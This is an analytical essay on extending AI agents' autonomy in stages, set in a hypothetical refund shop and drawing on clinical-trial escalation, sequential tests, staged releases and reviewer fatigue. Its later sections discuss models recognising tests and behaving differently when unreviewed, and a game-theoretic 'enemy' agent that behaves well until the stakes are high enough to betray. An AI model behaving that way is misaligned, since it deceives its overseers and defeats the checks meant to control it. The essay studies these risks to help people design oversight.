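*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999), by the economists Keller and Rady, suggests that a small change in conditions can sharply change the right amount of testing. In its model, demand switches at random, and a monopolist can learn about it only by trying different prices. Depending on conditions, the best policy is either to experiment heavily and track demand closely, or to experiment moderately and track it poorly, in which case the monopolist eventually gets trapped in a narrow range of prices. A small difference in how fast demand changes, or in how much the monopolist values future profits, can change which policy is best. A shop could similarly leave an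 agent switched off for years because it tests the agent too little to notice a fix. This may be the right decision if tests are expensive and fixes are rare, but the shop should check that those conditions still hold.

### Is regret the right measure?

One objection to using this theory is that minimizing regret can permit harm for the sake of information. At a constant rate of r changes per round, Garivier and Moulines's guarantee allows the method to choose an inferior option in a share of rounds proportional to √(r × ln(1/r)). At one change per 10,000 tasks, that share is about 3% multiplied by a constant, and it does not shrink over time. A hospital or bank would not accept a method that regularly let an untrustworthy agent act on real patients or customers just to see whether it had improved.

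The objection holds for the standard methods, which assume that the only way to learn about an option is to use it. But the refund shop can test an agent on old cases or under full review. It pays for these tests in wages and computing, and can keep retesting, as the theory recommends, without any customer having to receive a wrong refund. These tests can't reveal behaviour that appears only when nobody is checking. To learn about that, the shop has to let the agent handle some real refunds alone, and it needs a separate limit on how much damage such a trial could do, because a method with low average regret can still lose a lot of money in one week.

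## How large each step should be: lessons from clinical trials and staged releases

An organisation that decides to extend an agent's autonomy still has to choose how far to extend it and how long to wait before going further. If the refund shop learned of every unreviewed error immediately, it would hardly need steps for ordinary refunds. It could let the agent handle all of them without review, and resume reviewing as soon as the record looked bad. Small steps help when errors surface late, because they limit the harm that builds up before anyone notices. They also help when the agent is about to start a new kind of task, on which it has no record.

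Drug researchers have worked on one of these cases and software companies on the other. Doctors testing a new drug move to riskier doses, much as the shop might move the agent from ordinary returns to warranty claims. A software company releasing an update gives the same product to more and more people, much as the shop might let the agent act alone on a growing share of ordinary returns.

### Dose escalation

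In the first trial of a cancer drug, researchers usually look for the highest dose that causes serious side effects in no more than a tolerable share of patients, often between 20% and 33%. The traditional method is the 3+3 rule.

1. Give three patients the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a serious side effect, give the next three patients the next dose up. If two or more do, stop.
3. If exactly one does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the new three has a serious side effect, and otherwise stop.
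4. After stopping, recommend the dose below the one that failed.

If a dose causes serious side effects with probability p, the chance of moving up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

Suppose five doses cause serious side effects in 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 55% of patients, and the doctors want the one that affects 25%. By this formula, the rule recommends the right dose 37% of the time, a lower dose or none 47% of the time, and a higher dose 16% of the time. The rule is inaccurate because it uses very few patients and considers only the results at the current dose. It also has no target, so it makes the same recommendation whether doctors would accept serious side effects in 20% of patients or 33%.

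In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses all the results so far to choose the next dose. Doctors start with a curve that relates dose to risk and has one unknown number. After each result, they update their estimate of that number by Bayes' rule, recalculate the risk at every dose, and give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

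Suppose the five percentages above are the middle guess, and there are two other possible curves, one with each probability squared (25% becomes 6.25%) and one with its square root (25% becomes 50%). The doctors think all three curves are equally likely and cautiously begin at dose 2.

| Dose | Estimated risk before the trial | After three patients without side effects at dose 2 | After one side effect in three patients at dose 3 |
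|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 32% | 38% |
| 5 | 53% | 46% | 52% |

The estimated risk at dose 3 is closest to 25% after each set of results, so the next three patients also get dose 3. If one of them has a serious side effect, making two in six, the 3+3 rule stops and recommends dose 2. The continual reassessment method estimates the risk as 28% at dose 3 and 14% at dose 2, so it stays at dose 3, which is closer to 25%.

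In published simulations, the continual reassessment method has generally picked the right dose more often than the 3+3 design and has given more patients a dose close to it. The 1990 version could start at a fairly high dose if that dose looked best before the trial. Later versions usually start at a low dose and move up without skipping levels.

The 3+3 rule has to be adapted for refunds, because even an agent in the bad state handles three in a row without a serious error 98.5% of the time. The shop could treat a batch of 100 refunds as one patient. About 9.5% of batches contain a serious error in the good state and 39% in the bad state. Each step then takes 300 to 600 refunds, and the agent passes it 91% of the time in the good state and 32% in the bad state. If the agent is in the good state on the first three kinds of refund and in the bad state on the fourth, the shop stops in the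 right place 52% of the time and is about equally likely to stop too early or go too far.

The continual reassessment method would let the shop apply what it learned from ordinary returns to warranty claims. But this depends on risk rising from one level to the next. A higher dose of a drug is almost always more toxic, while a task that people find harder may be easier for a language model, and an update can reverse the order. Unless the shop has evidence that its levels are in order of difficulty, it is safer to treat each new kind of refund as nearly unknown.

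### Errors that surface weeks later

Some side effects appear months after treatment. Under the 3+3 rule, the doctors have to wait for each group of patients before they can treat the next. Cheung and Chappell (2000) extended the continual reassessment method so that patients still under observation count in part. If p is the probability of a side effect during the whole observation period, a patient who has finished the period without one contributes 1 − p to the likelihood. A patient who has been well for a share w of the period contributes

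1 − w × p.

A patient halfway through provides about half as much reassurance as one who has finished, but a patient who has had a side effect counts in full immediately.

Unreviewed refunds have the same problem, because the shop may hear of a mistake only when a customer complains or a bank disputes the payment. If errors surface evenly over six weeks, a refund paid three weeks ago with no complaint counts as half a clean task. Suppose the shop has just let the agent handle a new kind of refund alone, at 1,000 a week, and starts with a 50% chance that the agent is bad at it. As before, the shop needs evidence equal to 274 clean tasks to bring the chance of the bad state down to 25%.

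| Unreviewed refunds before the shop pauses | Time until the evidence equals 274 clean tasks | Expected serious errors if the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 274 | 6.3 weeks | 1.4 |
| 500 | 3.5 weeks | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 weeks | 5 |
| No pause | 1.8 weeks | 9 |

With a larger step, the shop gets an answer sooner but risks more errors while it waits. The first extra refunds save the most time. Raising the step from 274 refunds to 500 saves nearly three weeks and risks about one more error, while going from 1,000 to no pause saves about two days and risks four more. A shop in this position should probably choose a step of 500 to 1,000 refunds and then return to review until the evidence comes in.

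The weights have to match the real delays. If banks dispute payments only in the sixth week, the shop learns nothing about such errors from five weeks without a complaint. It would do better to base the weights on how long past errors took to surface, including errors made by employees.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. It warns that trials with planned changes along the way may be a poor choice if patients enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to learn their outcomes. AI agents are an extreme case. If a bad refund agent made 1,000 unreviewed refunds a week and its errors took an average of three weeks to discover, it would always have about 15 undiscovered errors, worth $15,000.

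### Repeated looks at the data

An organisation that moves in steps examines the record several times, and each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the shop wants a bad agent to have only a 5% chance of passing. It could require no serious errors in about 600 tasks, at most one in about 950, or at most four in about 1,830. Each of these tests meets the 5% standard if the shop chooses it in advance. But if the shop applies them in turn, along with the equivalent tests for two and three errors, and grants autonomy the first time the agent passes one, a bad agent gets through about 12% of the time.

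Wald's sequential test avoids this because its thresholds allow for a look after every task. Medical trials usually have only a few planned looks, each by a committee, and statisticians developed separate rules for them. Pocock (1977) used the same standard at every look, stricter than usual. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) made the standard extremely strict at first and close to the usual one at the end. The table gives both sets of thresholds for five evenly spaced looks and a total false positive rate of 5%. A trial stops early if a result at least as extreme would occur by chance less often than the figure shown for that look.

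| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Using 5% at each of the five looks would produce a false positive about 14% of the time.

Both methods fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983) removed this restriction by treating the 5% as a budget to spend as information accumulates. One of their spending rules imitates O'Brien and Fleming's. By the time a share t of the planned data is in, the trial may have spent

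2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The trial has spent 0.2% of probability after 40% of the data, 2.8% after 80%, and the full 5% at the end. If a meeting moves by two weeks, the committee recalculates the threshold from the amount of data it has. It must not move the meeting because the results look good.

O'Brien and Fleming's approach seems the better model for granting autonomy. A short record provides little evidence about rare or late errors, so granting autonomy early should require overwhelming evidence. Withdrawing it does not require such strong evidence. FDA's draft recommends that rules for stopping a trial because the drug seems not to work should be nonbinding, meaning the sponsor may ignore them without raising the false positive rate. Likewise, the shop can halt an expansion early for any reason without making a bad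 agent more likely to pass.

A shop that acts on q, the probability of the bad state, need not correct for repeated looks at the data if its starting beliefs and error rates are right. Many bad agents will reach the 25% line by luck, and the choice of that line already allows for them. The boundaries suit an organisation that wants to limit wrong grants whatever its starting beliefs, perhaps because a regulator or risk committee does not share them.

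Early stopping also makes results look better than they are. An agent that passes Wald's test after 734 tasks without an error has an observed error rate of zero, even if its true rate is 0.1%. According to FDA's draft, this happens because trials stop early mainly when the data are extreme, and the draft recommends estimates that correct for it. The shop should therefore not use the raw error rate from a successful stage to size the next one.

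Some of the draft's other recommendations also apply to agents. It sets limits on how early a trial may stop, because a convincing result on the main outcome can come before there is enough information about safety. It also warns that people who know the interim results may change how they run the trial. A refund reviewer who knows that the agent needs only one more week without errors to gain more autonomy might check less carefully for errors, so the shop could withhold the agent's running results from its reviewers. The draft also advises limiting the number and complexity of changes in a confirmatory trial. If the shop changes the model, adds warranty claims and halves the share of reviewed tasks in the same week, it will struggle to explain a rise in errors.

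E20 is not yet binding. FDA published the draft for comment in September 2025. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only one final guideline from the ICH assembly of June 2026, on good clinical practice, and *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not name E20 among those that progressed. Until E20 is final, existing national guidance remains valid. In the US this includes FDA's 33-page guidance on adaptive designs, described in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs* (Mezher, 2019). FDA also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026, open for comment until 13 March according to BioPharm International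 (2026).

### Time trends and concurrent controls

Some trials assign more patients to whichever treatment has done better so far. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2018) studied how these response-adaptive trials perform when conditions change during the trial, for example when later patients are less ill than earlier ones. The treatment that gets more of the later patients then looks better than it is. They calculated how much such trends raise the false positive rate and compared several corrections. In trials of more than two treatments, designs that protected the control group's share of patients performed well despite such trends.

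Every staged grant of autonomy has this problem, because the share of unreviewed tasks rises over time. Suppose the shop reviews 900 of 1,000 refunds in the first stage and 100 of 1,000 in the second. The agent behaves the same with and without review, but the second stage falls in the holiday season, when harder requests raise its error rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Staff check the unreviewed refunds the day after payment, so the shop knows the outcomes in both groups.

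| | Expected error rate, reviewed refunds | Expected error rate, unreviewed refunds |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Second stage | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Both stages together | 0.12% | 0.28% |

Combining the stages makes it look as if removing review more than doubles errors, although review makes no difference within either stage. If refunds had become easier instead, combining the stages would have made autonomy look safer than review.

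Comparing groups from the same period avoids the mistake. Medical researchers call such a group a concurrent control, and one from an earlier period a historical control. The shop would need to keep a randomly chosen share of refunds under review at every stage, including the last. If errors rise equally among reviewed and unreviewed refunds, something is affecting all refunds, such as a model update or a new kind of request. If errors rise only among unreviewed refunds, the agent or its customers may be behaving differently when nobody checks first. The shop could also keep using the old version of the agent for a small share of refunds, which would show whether a rise came from the new version or from the requests.

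The refunds for review must be chosen at random. If employees pick the ones that look suspicious, the reviewed group will seem worse. Employees can also send suspicious refunds to review, but these extra refunds should not count in the comparison.

By the earlier sampling figures, a tenth of the refund agent's tasks is too small a share. A fifth is enough, and costs $200 a week in lost savings while the agent is good. Serious errors are too rare for a quick comparison between groups of this size, since even a bad agent makes only one a week in 200 tasks. Near misses allow a faster comparison because they are more common. At the earlier rates, 200 refunds would produce about two blocked attempts a week in the good state and ten in the bad state, a difference that would usually be visible within a week.

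### A harm budget for the whole release

Software companies often release an update to a few users first and then to more. Apple's App Store spreads such a release over seven days on a fixed schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to calculate the schedule from the results. The company sets a budget for the total harm that the release may do, and a small tolerated probability, δ, of exceeding it. It then makes each stage as large as those limits allow.

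The method divides δ among the stages. If stage t has a tolerance of Δₜ, these must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ.

If a company tolerates a 5% total risk of exceeding its budget and divides that tolerance equally among four stages, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or 1.27%. Before each stage, the company estimates how much of the budget is left and finds the largest number of users that keeps the risk of exceeding it within that stage's tolerance. If no number is small enough, the company stops the release.

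For the first stage, the calculation is simple. Let a be the expected harm per user, v the variance of the company's uncertainty about that average, and s² the variance of the effect from one user to another. The largest stage m solves

m × a + z × √(m²v + ms²) = budget,

where z is the number of standard deviations that matches the stage's tolerance. Bad luck with individual users (ms²) partly averages out as the stage grows. Uncertainty about the average effect (m²v) does not, because if the update is harmful, it is harmful to everyone who gets it. In one set of simulations, with ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 units of harm, a 5% tolerance and almost no prior knowledge, this formula gives the update to only 13 users in the first stage. If the company knew that the average effect was zero, the same budget would allow 250 users, the most that the method ever treats in a stage of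 that size. (It stops at half because two equal groups give the most precise comparison.)

For the refund agent, we can keep the budget and tolerances but replace the normal distribution, which fits rare errors badly, with the good and bad states. Suppose the shop will accept losses of up to $5,000 from unreviewed errors, or five errors, over a release of four stages. It learns of the errors in a stage only when the stage ends. The chance of the bad state is 25%, so the largest first stage satisfies

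0.75 × P(6 or more errors | good) + 0.25 × P(6 or more errors | bad) ≤ 1.27%.

The first term is tiny, so a bad agent must have at most about a 5% chance of making six or more errors. A stage of about 525 refunds, in which such an agent would make 2.6 errors on average, meets this limit. The next stage depends on how the first one goes.

| Errors in the first 525 refunds | Chance of the bad state afterwards | Errors left in the budget | Largest next stage |
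|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5 | about 920 |
| 1 | 17% | 4 | about 440 |
| 2 | 51% | 3 | about 220 |

The budget only limits the size of a step, so the shop must decide separately whether the step is worth taking. After two errors, the budget would still allow another 220 unreviewed refunds, but the shop should return to full review because the chance of the bad state is far above the 25% break-even line.

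A company can also save part of its risk budget for later stages. In simulations where a new version did harm at first and improved later, Li, Mao and Bojinov found that this led to a faster release overall, because more of the budget was left when the version became good. They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from group averages. LinkedIn's data scientists had set no explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched one that kept most of the budget for the later stages. An organisation could use the same approach to work out how much risk it implicitly accepted when it granted autonomy in the past.

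When the method's assumptions held, simulated releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% tolerance, even when outcomes were far from normally distributed. The method requires the new version's effect to stay roughly constant or improve. It failed to control the risk when the effect kept getting worse, because it sizes each stage from the results of earlier ones.

This assumption fails for the refund agent because the agent can drift. After a very long clean record and with the budget intact, the shop might treat the agent as certainly good and allow a stage of about 1,880 refunds. If the agent had just turned bad, that stage would have a 91% chance of exceeding the budget, not 1.27%. If the shop allows for drift by keeping its doubt at or above the 2.5% floor and including the 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent turns bad before each task, the largest stage falls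 to about 860 refunds. Stages should stop growing at about this size, however good the record, unless the shop increases its budget or finds errors faster.

### Confidence bootstrapping

The harm budget suits errors that an organisation can tolerate a few times. For accidents that should never happen, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines an approach called confidence bootstrapping. A company runs a few self-driving vehicles, takes their safe operation as evidence for running more, and repeats. The paper examines how much further operation a given safety record supports.

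The simplest version starts from P, the assessor's prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor assumes nothing about how often a faulty system fails, and the method takes the worst case. Suppose the system has run for some time without an accident, and the company wants to run it for k times as long again. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the record so far, the probability of no accident in the next period is at least the smallest value of

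[P + (1 − P) × x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

for any x between 0 and 1. A system that fails often would already have failed, and one that almost never fails is unlikely to do so soon. The worst case lies between them.

Bishop and colleagues tabulate how far one can extrapolate from a record. The first two columns below give their figures for 95% confidence. The other two are calculated from those figures, assuming the system begins with 1,000 safe tasks and every step is as large as the rule allows.

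| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Next step, as a multiple of the whole record | Steps from 1,000 tasks to a million | Chance that there is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 4 | 8% |
| 90% | 3 | 5 | 10% |
| 82% | 1 | 10 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 38 | 50% |

The right step size depends heavily on the evidence gathered before release. A company with 92% prior confidence may run the system for five times as long as it already has, while one with 50% may add only a fifth of the system's running time so far.

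The multiples refer to the amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. With a constant number of vehicles and a multiple of 5, two safe months support another ten. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the record supports a further period of only 1.45 times the time elapsed (√(5 + 1) − 1). In one example, five vehicles run safely for 24 months and the company then adds ten a month. The record supports 600 more vehicle-months, which the larger fleet would use up in about ten months. Adding only three a month in the first year keeps the supported period from falling below 15.4 months. For an AI agent, doubling the number of tasks it does each month halves the time for which a record justifies its autonomy.

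A language model agent makes too many errors for this method, but the method could apply to the code that blocks any refund above the order's price. If engineers are 90% sure this code has no fault, 1,000 tasks without an oversized refund support running another 3,000. Bishop and colleagues think the safety monitors of self-driving vehicles could justify such confidence in a factory or a mine, but probably not on public roads.

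Under this version of the method, a single accident ends all confidence in the system because it shows that the system has a fault. A track record counts only for conditions similar to those in which it was earned, so one test vehicle cannot cover every region where a fleet will run. A new version of the system does not automatically inherit the record.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman, a safety engineer who works on self-driving cars, rejects this way of justifying a release. In the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that extending tests because earlier ones went well exposes road users to undue risk, and that assuming a system is "probably perfect" does not solve the problem. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he calls it unsafe to test for safety with no driver in the car, because the public would discover any fault by having an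 accident.

The arithmetic partly supports this objection. With 50% prior confidence, all 38 steps in the table meet the 95% standard. But if the system has a fault that causes accidents at random, continuing the release will eventually lead to one, so the total risk could be as high as 50%. Limiting the risk of each step therefore still allows a much larger risk over the whole release. The harm budget avoids this by dividing a single tolerance among all the stages.

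Bootstrapping can be used alongside other evidence. As in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of aircraft, confidence that an agent will stay reliable for much longer than its operating record rests mainly on what the company knew beforehand. Bishop and colleagues' proposed method makes that dependence visible and slows the expansion when prior confidence is low. It requires confidence only in the next period, because a company that waited for proof of very high reliability before any use might wait forever.

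*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* proposes extending operation based on the strength of the safety case (the whole argument and evidence that a system is safe) instead of miles driven. This is close to the reply, because prior confidence in Bishop and colleagues' method has to come from the same kind of evidence. The two differ mainly on how much a clean record should add. Where strangers could die, it should add little until the other evidence is strong. The refund shop has an easier task because it can build most of its record under review.

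Updates are harder to defend. According to *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, releasing updates in phases has the same problem as the original tests, because the first users of each update bear the risk that it is dangerous.

A small first stage limits the harm from one bad update, but the risk adds up over many updates. If the shop allows each update a 5% chance of exceeding its harm budget and installs five a year, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 23%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the shop has to either lower the limit to about 1% per update, which requires smaller first stages, or install fewer updates.

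## When behaviour under supervision does not predict autonomous behaviour

Extending autonomy in stages makes sense only if an agent's record at one level is evidence of how it will behave at the next. By Bayes' rule, completing a task without error is evidence that an agent is fit for the next level only if an unfit agent would have been more likely to get that task wrong.

Suppose the refund agent has handled refunds of up to $50, and the shop is thinking of letting it pay up to $500. The shop considers two kinds of agent equally likely. One makes a serious error on 0.1% of refunds of any size. The other does so on 0.11% of small refunds and 0.5% of large ones. After 1,000 clean small refunds, the odds of the second kind are

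1 × (0.9989/0.999)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

a probability of 47.5%. If the 1,000 refunds had been large, the probability would be 1.8%. Small refunds alone would bring it down to the break-even 25% only after about 11,000 clean ones, and even the better agent has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of a run that long. The record barely moves the odds because both kinds of agent would produce it.

Two agents can look this similar because the next level brings harder tasks, because reviewers don't see or record the errors, or because one of the agents acts differently without supervision.

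### Harder, longer and costlier tasks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Even a high overall reputation may not meet the requirements of a particular high-stakes task. A shop that cautiously starts its agent on the easiest refunds can inflate the agent's reputation in the same way.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets 1 step in 1,000 wrong, and any wrong step ruins the result. If an ordinary return takes one step and a warranty claim takes five, its error rate is 0.1% on returns and 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, on claims. Although the agent is equally reliable at each step, it is in the good state on returns and in the bad state on claims.

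The break-even error rate is lower when errors cost more. When an error on a refund costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.04%, so an agent that gets 0.1% of such refunds wrong is not reliable enough to handle them alone.

The shop can treat the old record as some evidence about the new work if it estimates how closely the two kinds of task are related. Suppose it thinks that an agent that is good at returns has a 60% chance of being good at warranty claims. However long the record on returns, a 40% chance remains that the agent is bad at claims. Reducing that to 25% takes about 173 clean claims, compared with 274 from even odds. If claims make up 5% of the agent's work, that takes about three and a half weeks. For a kind of refund that comes up only ten times a week, it would take 17 weeks. The shop should therefore time each step by how many tasks of the new kind the agent has handled,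 because weeks of familiar work add almost no evidence about how it handles them.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, though they suggest that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

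The experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, measured review quality more directly. The testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. (People also behave differently when nothing is at stake.)

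Tasks with missed errors are recorded as clean. If reviewers catch a share c of serious errors and the rest are never discovered, the shop sees errors on 0.1% × c of tasks in the good state and 0.5% × c in the bad state. The table shows how many apparently clean tasks it would take to lower the chance of the bad state from 50% to 25% if refund reviewers were as attentive as the testers.

| Share of serious errors that reviewers catch | Apparently clean tasks needed |
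|---|---|
| 100% | 274 |
| 17% (early in a session) | about 1,610 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | about 2,020 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | about 5,490 |

The effective sample size of a clean record is roughly its length multiplied by the catch rate, the share of failures that review detects. A team that assumes review catches every failure would stop at 274 tasks and estimate a 25% chance that the agent is in the bad state. If the catch rate is 13.6%, the correct estimate at that point is 46%.

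Reviewers may also become less attentive as the agent's record improves, because after weeks without seeing an error they have little reason to expect one. The latest part of a long clean record may then be the least informative, although it should be the best guide to the agent's present reliability. The shop can check for this by planting errors throughout the trial and tracking the share that reviewers catch. If that share falls, the shop should slow its grants of autonomy in proportion.

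### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Even when reviewers catch an error, they may record too little about it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how much this matters for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

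They applied conservative Bayesian inference to both kinds of log. In their example, an assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 decision in 9 billion, and believes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 1 in 10¹⁵. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a bound on its failure rate, and then fails once. With the coarse log, about 10 billion more correct decisions seem to restore the 95% confidence, but with the detailed log it takes about 10 trillion. If the assessor can set a lower limit only on the total failure rate, and not on the rate of each type, a single failure in the detailed log reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

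The method assumes the worst case that fits the evidence, but its answer is still dangerously optimistic when it uses the coarse log, because that log omits the type of each failure. A reliable monitor might fail occasionally in one way and almost never in another. A failure of the second type is then strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable, but the coarse log records it like any other failure.

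The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose that in the good state the agent wrongly rejects 0.099% of claims and pays a fraudster on 0.001%, while in the bad state it makes each error on 0.25% of claims. The total error rates are still 0.1% and 0.5%. After a long clean run has lowered the chance of the bad state to its 2.5% floor, the agent makes one error.

| What the log shows | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the bad state afterwards |
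|---|---|---|
| A serious error | 5 | 11% |
| A wrongly rejected claim | 2.5 | 6% |
| A payment to a fraudster | 250 | 86% |

The shop would leave the agent's autonomy in place if it had only the coarse log, but would withdraw that autonomy at once if the detailed log showed that the error was a payment to a fraudster. If nobody recorded the type of error, Salako and Muhammad's results imply that a cautious assessor should work out the answer for every possible type and use the worst, which is 86% here.

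The large numbers in the car example depend on illustrative assumptions, and the results hold only while the software and operating conditions stay the same. The two logs also lead to the same conclusion as long as there are no failures, so the missing detail doesn't affect a first grant of autonomy based on a spotless record. But it matters a great deal when the shop has to decide how soon to restore autonomy after an error. By then it may be too late to collect the detail, so reviewers should record the type of every error from the start.

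### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones.

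This experiment measured what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' behaviour changed little when they remarked that they were being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Counting such remarks isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

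Test results can overstate or understate an agent's reliability in real work. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences, as Li and colleagues point out.

For the refund shop, the worrying case is an agent that makes errors on 0.1% of tasks under review and 0.5% when it acts alone. Suppose the shop gives this a 10% chance at first, and divides the rest equally between an agent that is always good and one that is always bad. A long clean record under review rules out the agent that is always bad, but it can't separate the other two. The chance that the agent is good only under review rises to

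10% / (10% + 45%) ≈ 18%.

The record has made this kind of agent more likely, just as a long clean record did for the agent with clustered errors. At a probability of 18%, the shop should still let the agent act. But if the probability had started above about 14%, it would have ended above 25%, and no amount of reviewed work could have justified autonomy. Extending the trial doesn't help in that case, so the shop has to observe the agent under conditions closer to the next level of autonomy.

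### Sobel's enemy

Economists studied a deliberate version of this problem long before it arose with AI. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes a person who must decide whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy, when only that person's actions can show which. An enemy gains by acting like a friend for a while, because people keep trusting someone who has been reliable. The enemy then exploits that trust when the stakes are high enough.

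A simplified calculation shows why small stakes reveal so little. Suppose an enemy handles the shop's refunds, can steal one of them, and then loses the shop's trust for good. Of every 100 refunds, 99 are for $50 and one is for $5,000. The enemy values a gain 0.1% less for each task it has to wait. If it waits for a large refund, the value V of being trusted solves

V = 0.01 × $5,000 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V,

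which gives about $4,550. Stealing $50 would throw most of this away, so the enemy handles every small refund correctly. If an employee approves all large refunds during the trial, the record contains none of the tasks that would expose the enemy, however long the trial lasts. A single $5,000 refund that the agent paid correctly without review would be better evidence than thousands of $50 ones.

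Sobel's model therefore gives no reason to extend a trial at low stakes. It suggests counting how often the agent has had a real opportunity to do serious harm.

### Watson's case for starting small

If high stakes are informative but dangerous, one answer is to raise them gradually. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. They set the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. When their plan must be one they would never want to renegotiate, the only remaining equilibrium has them start with low stakes.

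The version in Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, is closer to the shop's position, because only one side is in doubt about the other. In each period, a principal chooses the stakes, and an agent cooperates or betrays. Count the gain from one period of cooperation at full stakes as 1 and the gain from betrayal at full stakes as x. Let δ be the value now of a gain of 1 in the next period. An agent that means to betray will wait at least one more period if

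next stakes / present stakes > (x − 1)/(δx).

In the paper's numerical example, δ is about 0.905, and x for untrustworthy agents ranges from about 11.5 to 30. An agent with x = 30 waits to betray if the stakes grow by more than about 7% a period, and one with x = 11.5 waits if they grow by more than 1%. If the principal raises the stakes slowly, the benefits of cooperation are delayed, but untrustworthy agents betray early, when they can do little damage. Raising the stakes quickly gives those agents a reason to behave well until they can do a lot of damage.

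Under a common plan, such as doubling the refund limit every month, a hostile agent gains more by waiting for the next increase unless it discounts gains by at least half each month. An agent that waits will behave well in the meantime, so the good record that leads to each increase is no evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

Starting with small stakes and raising them gradually also makes cooperation with trustworthy agents possible, however rare they are, as Hua and Watson show. If the principal could choose only full trust or none, no trust would be possible when trustworthy agents were rare enough.

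But the principal must not raise the stakes faster than planned after a good start. Suppose every untrustworthy agent would betray in the first period. The principal would then be sure that an agent that cooperated was trustworthy, and would want to go straight to full stakes. An untrustworthy agent that expected this would cooperate in the first period too, so cooperation would no longer show that an agent was trustworthy. Likewise, a product team that can shorten a trial whenever the early results look good weakens the evidence those results provide. *Starting Small and Commitment* studies the best plans available to the two partners without the 1999 condition on renegotiation. Under those plans, the partners' behaviour quickly distinguishes the trustworthy from the untrustworthy.

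### How well the analogy fits AI agents

These models describe players with stable aims, a memory of the relationship and a good idea of what comes next. A refund agent usually has none of these. It doesn't keep the money, it may start each conversation with no memory of the last, and it may never learn that the shop plans to raise its limit. Thousands of copies may run at once, so there is no single moment of betrayal. The shop can also give the agent the same case a hundred times or restore last month's version, which no lender can do with a borrower.

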